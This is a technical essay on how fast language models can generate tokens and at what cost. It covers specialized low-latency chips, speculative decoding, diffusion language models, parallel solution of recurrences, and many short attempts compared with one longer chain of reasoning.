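Companies rarely run a model as fast as they can. The largest version of GPT-4 that Erdil considers, which is based on reports of its design, generates at most 106 tokens a second, using 460 H100s to serve a single conversation. At his assumed rent of two dollars an hour per GPU, this costs about $2,400 per million tokens. If each conversation runs at 61 tokens a second instead, 100 GPUs can serve 213 conversations at once for $4.53 per million tokens. Raising the speed by 74 percent therefore multiplies the cost per token by about 500.

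In the simple formula, the fastest setup costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. That estimate is too low because the formula leaves out the limit on how much data the connections between GPUs can carry. Each conversation adds to the data that the GPUs exchange, so a company that wants to go faster has to serve fewer people at once, and each of them pays for a larger share of the hardware.

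To explain the speeds that companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed, so customers would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a smaller premium. Fast mode costs twice the standard rate, and customers who can wait pay half. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic offers the same speedup for Claude Fable 5.2 at double the price.

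Under Steinhardt's rule, doubling the cost would quadruple the speed. These offers aren't a proper test of the rule because prices can differ from costs, but a speedup of 2.5 times is about what we would expect if fixed delays reduced the gain.

### Chips built for low latency

GPUs keep most of a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. Some newer machines keep them in SRAM, a kind of memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster but takes up far more room per bit, so a large model needs many processors.

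Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how the weights stay on the wafers while tokens pass through layers spread across them. Wafers can't share the work of a single layer in this arrangement, so each token still passes through them in turn. But the arrangement removes the slow trips to outside memory, and while one wafer works on one user's token, the others can work on other users' tokens.

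OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras gives the same figure. Both companies benefit from reporting a high number, and "up to" may describe the best case. In August 2026, only selected customers could use the mode.

Whole tasks sped up less than token production did. In Cerebras's own test on office work, Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times as fast as standard GPT-5.6 Sol. If tokens really came 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 percent of the original time went to something other than producing tokens, such as running tools. Er also reports that Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, although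 Ultrafast mode produced tokens 11 times as fast.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips based on technology that Nvidia obtained from the start-up Groq for $20 billion. Each chip has only about half a gigabyte of memory, all of it SRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. The next fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favors Nvidia, because its rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services shared their hardware among customers. Nvidia also showed a demonstration running at 10,996 tokens a second, a figure its speaker described as "self-reported".

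At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. About 62 chips can hold the model at one byte per weight, and each can read its whole memory in about 3 microseconds. The arithmetic takes even less time. So if the model runs once per token, reading weights accounts for only about 1 percent of that time. The rest must come from other sources, such as messages between chips, delays within them, and the stored keys and values for the 100,000 tokens of text in the test. A message between chips takes 0.35 microseconds, so 290 microseconds is enough for about 830 messages in a row.

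Gemma 4 31B is small, though. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 of these chips, or eight racks, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's presentation didn't cover models of that size.

OpenAI has developed a chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gives OpenAI's results on three open models with 120 billion to a trillion weights. Jalapeño's latency was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower than that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. At the fastest settings the GB300 had reached, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt was 8.6 to 104 times Nvidia's. A GPU pushed to its highest speed serves very few users for the power it draws, which helps explain such large ratios. OpenAI didn't test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer system.

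GPUs have become faster too. Nvidia reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) that Astra's Ultrafast mode runs at up to eight times Astra's standard speed on Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on these GPUs. Such a large gain without special chips suggests that the standard service runs far below the speed the hardware allows, as we would expect given that faster service costs more.

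| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 10,996 | Nvidia |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Not disclosed | Cerebras | Up to 750 | OpenAI and Cerebras |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | Nvidia GPUs | About 150 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 103 | Artificial Analysis |

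### Whether tokens per second measures thinking

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, and read about four words a second. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI says companies used to consider 10 tokens a second fast enough, because users could hardly read any faster. Claude Fable 5.2 produces 103 tokens a second, or about 77 words, which is almost 20 times as fast as people read. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras writes up to 560 words a second, or 140 times reading speed. Going by the independent figure, Gemma 4 31B writes about 2,600 words a second, or 640 times reading speed.

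Erdil argues in a post that, despite this, no current model thinks faster than a person in any meaningful sense. If the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a forward pass takes 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, as Erdil estimates, a brain has enough computing power to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil recommends comparing total computing power instead.

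By the hundred-step rule, a brain would need about half a second to get through 100 layers, regardless of its computing capacity. But in the quarter of a second it takes to read a word, the brain does 250 to 2,500 times as many operations as a model does in the forward pass for one token, if the very rough estimate of the brain's computing power is right. One word of human thought may therefore be equivalent to many tokens.

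In the discussion below the post, a participant objected that whenever AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Another replied that the size of the gap varies widely. Computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but a model that wrote 50 tokens a second was only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. Chess is a counterexample to the objection. In 1997 a program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they had. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at normal speed at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

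Quality also complicates the comparison, because a company can make a model faster by making it less capable. According to Erdil's formula, a model with half the layers produces tokens twice as fast. But it does half as many dependent steps per token, so on a hard problem it may need more tokens to reach the same answer, or fail to reach it.

The best models now often use their speed to reason for longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 for intelligence but 72nd of 73 for performance, which reflects how long it takes to finish a task. At maximum effort, the model takes almost four minutes to produce the first token of an answer, long enough to write about 24,000 tokens of reasoning. An average task in the firm's tests takes it 44 minutes.

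GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite effect. OpenAI reports that it got better results than earlier models in several tests while writing substantially fewer tokens. In simulated computer work, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Producing tokens faster and needing fewer of them could each account for part of the time saved.

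The fairest measure of thinking speed is therefore the time a model takes to finish a task at a given quality. Tokens per second determines how long a chain of a given length takes, but it can't be compared directly between models, let alone between models and people.

### How low latency could go

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that the speeds of 2025 were far from the limit. It cites a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. The essay lists ten ways to go faster and guesses that together they could cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

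Several ways to speed up a model reduce the number of tokens it must produce. A programming language designed for AI could fit more meaning into each token, and training could shorten a model's reasoning or compress it into a few forward passes. Other methods make each pass faster by removing weights, storing them with fewer digits or merging several layers into one wide layer. The hardware could run at a higher clock rate with better cooling, use light instead of electrical signals, or have a finished model's weights built permanently into its circuits. A company could also run several short chains of thought at once and keep the best, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers before the user gives them.

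A 150-fold speedup is plausible for some tasks, since three independent speedups of a little over fivefold each would multiply to that. But merging layers and compressing reasoning into a few passes aren't independent, because both cut the number of dependent steps, and cutting those steps is harmless only if the task didn't need them. The essay compares its goal to virtual reality headsets, which draw a new scene every 10 milliseconds. However, a headset can compute most of its pixels separately, while each token of a program depends on the tokens before it.

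It also describes hypothetical chips running at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant. If voltage had to rise in proportion to frequency, going from 5 to 100 gigahertz would multiply a chip's power consumption by 8,000. A chip with a model built into it also can't run later models, so a company would need a good reason to want that much speed.

In the discussion below Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips went further and proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit. An H100 has about 560,000 such circuits and reuses them for different weights, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer argued that the model could then run about a million times as fast as the brain.

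The reply was that signals can't travel faster than light. A machine with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, roughly one for each connection in a brain on some estimates, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the 1,000 a second the engineer had assumed for the brain, not a million times. The engineer answered that nobody would use one clock. Thousands of chips, joined by optical links, would each have their own fast clock, and each group of chips would handle one layer. This solves the clock problem, but a token still has to cross the machine as it passes from layer to layer.

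The delay from distance is much smaller in a compact machine. If each of the 320 exchanges per token in Llama 3 70B crosses the machine once, the crossings take at least a millisecond in a machine a kilometre wide, but only about a microsecond in one a metre wide. Packing the chips that closely makes them harder to cool, so heat is likely to become a problem before the speed of light does.

Speed is also limited by the operations that must run one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted at most 11,662 operations in a row per token for Gemma 3 27B, which is close in size to Gemma 4 31B. If each operation took a nanosecond, about one tick of a GPU's clock, and moving data took no time, a token would take about 12 microseconds. The model would then produce about 86,000 tokens a second, 25 times the independent figure for the Groq rack. This estimate is rough because multiplications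 often take several ticks and the count is an upper bound.

These figures partly answer a question someone asked in 2022, whether AI could think a thousand or a million times faster than people. A thousand times human reading speed is about 5,300 tokens a second, and Nvidia's own demonstration with a 31-billion-weight model ran at twice that. A million times would require a token every 0.19 microseconds. A 5 gigahertz clock ticks fewer than a thousand times in that interval, far too few for a chain of 11,662 operations.

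## Ways to get several steps for the time of one

A transformer has to write new text one token at a time, but it can check a finished passage in a single pass, as it does in training. This lets a system guess a stretch of text ahead and correct it afterwards.

### Drafting and checking

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Processors have long done something similar when a program reaches a fork. They predict which branch the program will take, start work on it, and throw the work away if the prediction was wrong.

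Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a round as follows:

1. The small model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model reads the text with the draft in place. In one pass, it computes its own probabilities for each drafted position and for the position after them.
3. The program goes through the draft in order and accepts or rejects each token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft.
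4. The program uses the large model's probabilities to choose one more token. This replaces the rejected token or, if the whole draft passed, extends it.

Even a useless draft leaves one new token, so the large model never needs more passes than it would have needed alone.

The rule for accepting tokens keeps the large model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the text so far is "The cat". The large model would continue with "sat" 60 percent of the time, "slept" 30 percent and "ran" 10 percent, while the small model's figures are 80, 10 and 10. The small model proposes "sat" too often, so the program accepts it only 60 times out of 80. It always accepts "slept" and "ran". In 100 rounds, 60 drafts of "sat", 10 of "slept" and 10 of "ran" are accepted. In the other 20, the program rejects "sat" and writes "slept", the only word that the small model proposes too rarely. The totals are 60, 30 and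 10, which match the large model's percentages.

In this example 80 percent of drafted tokens pass. If a share a passes at every position, the average number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + … + a<sup>k</sup> = (1 − a<sup>k+1</sup>) / (1 − a)

The first token is certain, the second needs one acceptance, the third needs two in a row, and so on. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, one pass of the large model yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens.

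| Share accepted | 4 drafted tokens | 8 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 10 |

The last column is 1/(1 − a), the same as the limit in Amdahl's law if a is the parallel share of the work. The large model still needs a pass for every token the small model gets wrong, however long the drafts are.

Drafting also takes time. If a pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, a round with k drafted tokens takes as long as 1 + kc large passes, and the speedup is the yield divided by 1 + kc. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two pairs of models on school mathematics problems, with three drafted tokens per round. Llama 3 70B accepted 75 percent of the tokens its small model drafted, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 81 percent. But c was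 about 0.125 for the first pair and 0.375 for the second, so the formula gives a speedup of 2.0 for the first and only 1.4 for the second.

### What drafting gains in practice

With four drafted tokens, the large model computes five positions to get 3.4 tokens on average, which is about 50 percent more arithmetic per token than it would do alone. The extra arithmetic adds little time when a GPU serves one user and has unused arithmetic capacity. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can make a large model up to twice as fast at a fixed cost, because several tokens share one reading of the weights and one set of delays between chips.

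But batching uses the same spare arithmetic. A GPU that could fit about 300 conversations into a pass can fit only about 60 when each one needs five positions checked. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested one drafting method with vLLM, software that companies use to serve models, and found that the speedup fell from 1.73 to 1.21 as the batch grew from 1 to 128. *JS²* (2026) reports that under a high enough load, drafting even one token makes the service slower than drafting none.

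The vLLM test used EAGLE, which adds a small drafting network to the large model so that the drafter can use the model's internal results. *CAST* (2026) measured higher speedups for EAGLE's successor, EAGLE-3. Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* advertises up to a threefold speedup from drafters made for the Gemma 4 models.

| Drafting method | Large model | Speedup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, batch of 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
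| EAGLE, batch of 128 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.21 | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, long reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 1.64 to 1.80 | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, two draft sizes | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 and 2.6 | *CAST* |
| Google's drafters | Gemma 4 | Up to 3 | Google |

A gain of 1.5 to 3 times is useful but small compared with the differences between chips. Larger gains may be possible. Liu, Yu and colleagues calculated that a perfect predictor of which of two drafting methods would do better, and how many of its tokens would be accepted, could reach a speedup of 4.9 times.

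In ordinary speculative decoding, the drafter has to wait for each check to finish before starting the next draft. Kumar, Dao and May (2026), in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, put the drafter on its own GPU and have it predict each check's result while the check is still running. With four drafted tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 500,000 possible results, because the large model can stop at any of five points and then add any token. The drafter prepares continuations for the few most likely results. It can predict the added token with up to 90 percent accuracy, and if it prepared for the actual result, the next draft is ready at once. This was on average 30 percent faster than the best existing methods and up to five times as fast as decoding without drafts. It used five GPUs, while ordinary speculative decoding used four.

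### Why wider guessing soon stops paying

A drafter can also propose several alternatives for each position, making the draft a branching tree. More hardware allows a bigger tree, but the tree has to grow very fast to reach further ahead. Suppose the large model is always equally likely to choose either of two tokens. Covering every continuation for nine tokens takes 1,022 drafted tokens, and covering nineteen takes about a million, so a thousandfold increase in parallel work adds ten tokens per pass.

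Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove a general version of this. If the large model can check P tokens at once, the average number of tokens gained per pass is at most

((μ + μ₂) / μ²) × log P + a constant

Here μ is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, and μ₂ is a related average that gives more weight to unlikely tokens. The gain grows only with the logarithm of parallel capacity, and it shrinks as the model's output becomes less predictable.

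The proof assumes that drafting takes no time and that the uncertainty at one position is independent of the text before it. Pankratov and Alistarh call the second assumption unreasonable for real language, though their tests on Llama models agreed well with the bound. The proof also covers only drafters that make no random choices. A drafter that drew its tokens with exactly the large model's probabilities would never have one rejected under the rule for "The cat", however uncertain the large model was. For drafters that choose randomly, rejections depend on how well the small model imitates the large one.

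Liu, Yu and colleagues tested tree drafts with Qwen3-8B. When the model checked 21 drafted tokens instead of 3, its output rose only from 2.25 to 2.92 tokens per pass, though no branch in the test was longer than three tokens. The larger tree helped a little with one user, but with a batch of 64 it made the service slower than using no draft.

### Filling in many tokens at once

Diffusion language models can generate tokens in any order. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills in several per round, anywhere in the text. If it fills in 16 per round, a 1,000-token answer takes 63 rounds instead of 1,000 passes.

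The model chooses all the tokens in a round independently, so they may not fit together. Suppose two blanks should hold either "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills both at once, half of its answers will be "San Angeles" or "Los Diego". If it fills one blank first, it can choose the other to match, but this takes a second round.

The number of rounds a text needs should therefore depend on how strongly its tokens depend on each other. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind, which ties the quality of the result to the information that tokens share. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) extends such results from models that use masks to models that start from random tokens or numerical noise. The number of passes these models need grows with a measure of the dependence among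 tokens, which can be much smaller than the length of the text. For one artificial family of texts of length d, they need about √d passes, while a model that uses masks may need about d. For 10,000 tokens, that is roughly 100 passes compared with 10,000. These theorems describe what a well-trained network could do, and are little evidence of how well today's networks do it.

The rounds of a diffusion model often don't add serial depth, even though they run one after another. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues consider a diffusion model whose network can compute only functions in TC0 in each round, as is the case for a single transformer pass. They prove that every problem such a model solves with high probability is also in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds.

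The proof uses an earlier theorem about how fast a diffusion model's output approaches the right distribution. After T rounds, the remaining error is at most

c × (d (log T)³ / T + ε √(log T))

where c is a constant, d is the number of independent ways in which the answer can vary, and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove noise. If d stays fixed as problems get bigger and ε is small enough, some fixed T brings the error below one half for problems of every size. A fixed number of shallow rounds is still shallow. A majority vote among many copies, all run in parallel, then removes the remaining randomness.

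The theorem doesn't apply if d grows quickly with the size of the problem, or if the network is poorly trained or trained for some other purpose. The second exception matters for puzzles with exactly one solution, for example. A perfect noise remover would output the solution to such a puzzle in one pass, from any starting point. More rounds might therefore help only an imperfect network, and the theorem doesn't cover an imperfect network if its errors are large.

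In *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025) prove that a diffusion model built on such a network, given enough scratch space, can evaluate any circuit in as many rounds as the circuit has layers. Every gate gets its own position in the text, and each round fills in one layer. The circuit with a million gates in ten layers, which took a million tokens of chain of thought, takes ten rounds. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because the network here works out only the next layer and leaves later positions masked, while an accurate noise remover would have to predict all the layers at once. The construction doesn't get around serial depth, since a circuit with a million layers still takes a million rounds.

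Jiang and colleagues also find that a diffusion model can do more if it can change tokens it has already written. Suppose it has to produce a random row of bits with an even number of 1s. In the first round, it can fill the row with random bits. In the second, it replaces each bit with 1 if that bit differs from the next one and with 0 if it doesn't, comparing the last bit with the first. Because the comparisons end back at the first bit, the number of differences is always even, and so is the number of 1s. Two rounds are therefore enough for a row of any length. A model that can't revise its tokens needs more rounds as the row gets longer.

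There is less evidence than theory about how much quality suffers when a model fills in more tokens per round. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jacob Austin and colleagues in which a diffusion model predicted text about equally well with 32 rounds as with 1,024, which suggests that most rounds added little. But the score was an average over all tokens, and a few wrong tokens can ruin a calculation while hardly changing that average. Liu and colleagues also link their theorem to the mediocre results of diffusion models on longer outputs. They cite studies from 2021 to 2024 for this, but Jiang and colleagues cite later, larger diffusion models that compete with ordinary models.

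It is safer to use diffusion for drafting. The diffusion model proposes a whole block at once, and an ordinary large model rejects mistakes like "San Angeles". With blocks of 16 tokens, *DFlash* (2026) reports an average speedup of 4.9 times on Qwen3 models when the large model always picks its most likely token, and 4.1 times when it picks at random according to its probabilities. Those tests used research software, which runs the large model without drafting less efficiently than vLLM does. On Llama 3 8B in vLLM, *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) measured speedups of 2.59 times with an improved diffusion drafter and 1.48 times with EAGLE-3.

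### Solving a recurrence for all its steps together

In 2023 two research teams showed how to compute all the states of a recurrent network in parallel, using Newton's method for solving equations. The program guesses every state at once, measures how inconsistent neighbouring guesses are, and corrects them all.

For example, suppose a sequence starts at 1, and each later number comes from squaring the previous one, adding 1 and dividing by 4. The graph of this rule is a curve, but it is nearly straight close to any guess. Each correction replaces the curve at every step with its tangent line at the current guess, then solves the resulting chain of linear equations.

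| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one correction | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After two corrections | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.2734 | 0.2686 | 0.2679 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.2744 | 0.2688 | 0.2679 |

A chain of lines can be solved quickly in parallel, because each pair of neighbouring lines combines into a single line. A chain of 1,000 lines takes ten stages. Every number is within 0.001 of its true value after two corrections, and within a millionth after three. Three corrections take about 30 stages in total, instead of 1,000 steps.

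*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) traces the fast solution for linear chains to work in 1973 for the ILLIAC IV, a machine designed to have 256 processors. Two years later, Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that many nonlinear recurrences can't get the same kind of speedup in general. Newton's method is consistent with their result because it doesn't guarantee that a few corrections will be enough. Each correction makes at least one more step exact, so a chain of 1,000 steps never needs more than 1,000 corrections, but a program that needed that many would be slower than one that took the steps one at a time.

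*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a few corrections are enough depends on the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a small difference between two states grows. After t steps, the difference has changed by a factor of about e<sup>λt</sup>. If λ is negative, differences shrink toward zero and the system is predictable. The number of corrections then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T. Each correction takes about log T stages, so the total is about (log T)² stages.

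If λ is positive, the system is chaotic. When differences double at each step, an error of a billionth at step 1 is as large as the answer by about step 31. Guesses can then satisfy the rule almost perfectly at every step and still be completely wrong at the end, so the disagreements between neighbouring guesses hardly help the program find the true values.

In experiments with recurrent networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of corrections rose sharply just where λ passed zero. On an H100, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as taking the steps in order when the network was predictable, and about ten times slower when it was chaotic. Gonzalez and colleagues also tested nine chaotic systems from physics and other sciences for 30,000 steps each. Five of them show the range:

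| System | Corrections for the system itself | Corrections for an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 30,000 | 3 |
| Rössler | 29,288 | 7 |
| Thomas | 12,747 | 7 |
| ABC | 4,243 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 697 | 14 |

An observer is a program that receives some measurements of a system and estimates the rest of its state. New measurements keep correcting its errors, so the observer is predictable even when the system isn't. Despite the contrast in the first row, the observer doesn't forecast the chaos. It needs measurements from the whole run, and the system or a simulation of it has to go through that run to produce them.

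A system can be unstable in places and still be predictable on average. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a jittering particle in a landscape with two valleys. On the ridge between them, a tiny push determines which way the particle goes, but the particle spends most of its time in the valleys, where differences between nearby paths shrink. The number of corrections grew more slowly than the number of steps.

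This result lets engineers design recurrent networks that train quickly on parallel hardware. Danieli and colleagues have trained a language model with 7 billion weights this way, limiting the size of its weights to keep it stable. Memory is a practical obstacle. If the state is a list of 1,000 numbers, the basic method stores a table of a million numbers for every step. Gonzalez's less demanding versions don't store these tables, though they may need more corrections.

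Predictability also limits what the network can compute. The guarantee assumes that differences die out from every possible state, so the effects of early inputs fade too. If differences halve at each step, the effect of an input falls below a millionth of its original size after 20 steps. Such a network can't carry an exact intermediate result through a long calculation in its state alone, though that ability is what made recurrence attractive for serial problems.

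### Which steps can be guessed

Speculative decoding, diffusion and Newton's method all guess the results of later steps and then correct the guesses, so they save the most time when a small computation can predict the result of a large one. They don't speed up a time-lock puzzle, because each remainder looks random to anyone who hasn't done the squaring. A draft would almost never be right, and a slightly wrong guess gives no information about how to correct it.

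When a model edits a computer program, most of the new version repeats the old one, so the drafter doesn't need to be a neural network. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a simple program that searches the earlier text for the last few tokens and copies whatever followed them. Its speedup was up to twice that of EAGLE when the output overlapped heavily with the request.

Long reasoning is also fairly easy to guess. On difficult science questions, the copying program sped up Qwen3-8B by 1.50 to 1.58 times, nearly as much as EAGLE-3. It guessed more tokens per pass in long answers than in short ones, because the model kept repeating the same variables, equations and phrases. The guesses got worse when the model turned to its final answer.

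Copying can't supply a new idea, so much of this gain must come from text that adds little to the argument. Each step where the large model works out something new still needs its own pass. The savings from drafting and from shorter reasoning probably overlap, because a model trained to leave out repetition would finish sooner but give a drafter less text it could guess.

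## Many attempts at once compared with one longer attempt

Drafting and checking produce the same chain of thought in less time. A company with spare processors can also use more computation on a question, either by letting the model write a longer chain, one token after another, or by running many separate chains and picking one answer at the end. Apart from the picking, separate attempts are embarrassingly parallel, so with enough chips a thousand of them take only as long as the slowest one.

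*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual ways to choose an answer from many attempts. Best-of-n uses a scoring program, often another language model, to rate n answers and chooses the one with the highest score. Majority voting chooses the most frequent answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the attempts that gave the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. A scorer can pick out a right answer that came up only once, but only if it is reliable.

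### What extra attempts can add

If each attempt has a chance q of being right, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
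| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

The formula applies to one question at a time, so you can't use it with only a model's average score on a test. A model that scores 50 percent might have an even chance on every question, in which case ten attempts at each would almost always include a right answer. But extra attempts wouldn't help if the model always got the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, which might also be the case.

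The system also has to identify the right answer among the n attempts. This is easy for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every line, and fairly easy for computer programs that come with good tests. Most questions have no such checker, so the system has to choose the most common answer or rely on a scorer.

A vote works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30 percent of attempts are right and no wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time, a vote among 100 attempts will almost always pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 percent of the time, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

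### When every step has to be guessed

Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and each attempt gets a step right with probability 0.9 but has no way to detect mistakes. An attempt gets every step right with probability 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000, so a 95 percent chance of at least one success requires about 113,000 attempts. A single chain in which each mistake is detected and the step redone needs only about 111 steps on average. The separate attempts, run in parallel, would finish slightly sooner, after 100 steps, but would do about 100,000 times as much work.

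Liu and colleagues mention a similar tradeoff in reinforcement learning. A program can guess an entire trajectory at random and check all its steps in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the trajectory's length. The same method works for the circuit with six gates, where 64 processors could each take one combination of outputs and check every gate at once. One round of checking would then replace five rounds of calculation, but a circuit with 1,000 gates would need about 10<sup>301</sup> processors.

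In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested how badly short attempts can do. The model gets a list of connected points that form something like two identical mazes. It also gets a starting point and two exits, and has to decide which exit is in the same maze as the start. Each maze is a row of junctions. A short corridor and a long one lead from each junction to the next, and a third corridor is a dead end.

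A small transformer trained on shortest routes couldn't tell which corridor was the short one. It had three choices at the first junction and four at each later one, because the long corridor it hadn't taken also led back. With d junctions, its chance of guessing the whole route was

1 / (3 × 4<sup>d−1</sup>)

With five junctions, a single attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 2,300 attempts. With ten junctions, it takes about 2.4 million. In the test with five junctions, this network never produced a valid route. A network of the same design, trained on records of a search that included wrong turns, solved every maze but produced longer chains.

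Mirtaheri and colleagues trained another network on routes that were direct but not always the shortest. At first it found valid routes through 21 percent of mazes with three junctions. They then retrained it on its own successful answers, some of which included backtracking. After four rounds, it succeeded on 92 percent, and its chains were longer on average.

Larger models showed a similar pattern. Three models with 32 billion weights each needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and voting between shorter attempts hardly helped. Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved, under a standard assumption about TC0, that a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length can't do much better than guessing on large enough versions of the problem, while one chain of polynomial length can solve them all.

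But finding a route isn't inherently serial. Processors that share their results can trace long connections in few rounds, as in pointer doubling. Separate attempts require exponential computation because they don't share results, so a dead end found in one isn't ruled out in the others.

### Longer chains against votes

Mazes are designed to put short attempts at a disadvantage, so tests on ordinary questions matter more. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to write chains of a requested length. A right answer earned one point, and each token over or under the requested length subtracted 0.0003 points. The paper compared longer chains with votes among shorter ones on four sets of mathematics problems, including the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students. Voting raised accuracy, in some cases by more than 10 percent, but it was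 almost always less accurate than a longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

In one of the paper's examples, the model was limited to 512 tokens. It added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly and checked the square root that followed. A vote among several shorter attempts might also have caught the error, since the others probably wouldn't have made the same one.

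The comparison is fair because the same model wrote both the long and the short chains. However, the model was small, and the longest chains it had to write were only 3,600 tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a clearer advantage for serial thinking in tasks that take a model many turns. At each turn, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights either wrote a chain of thought or took a vote among many direct answers, with about the same total number of tokens either way. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and far worse than the chain of thought. Voting can't help much if most of the direct answers are wrong in the same way.

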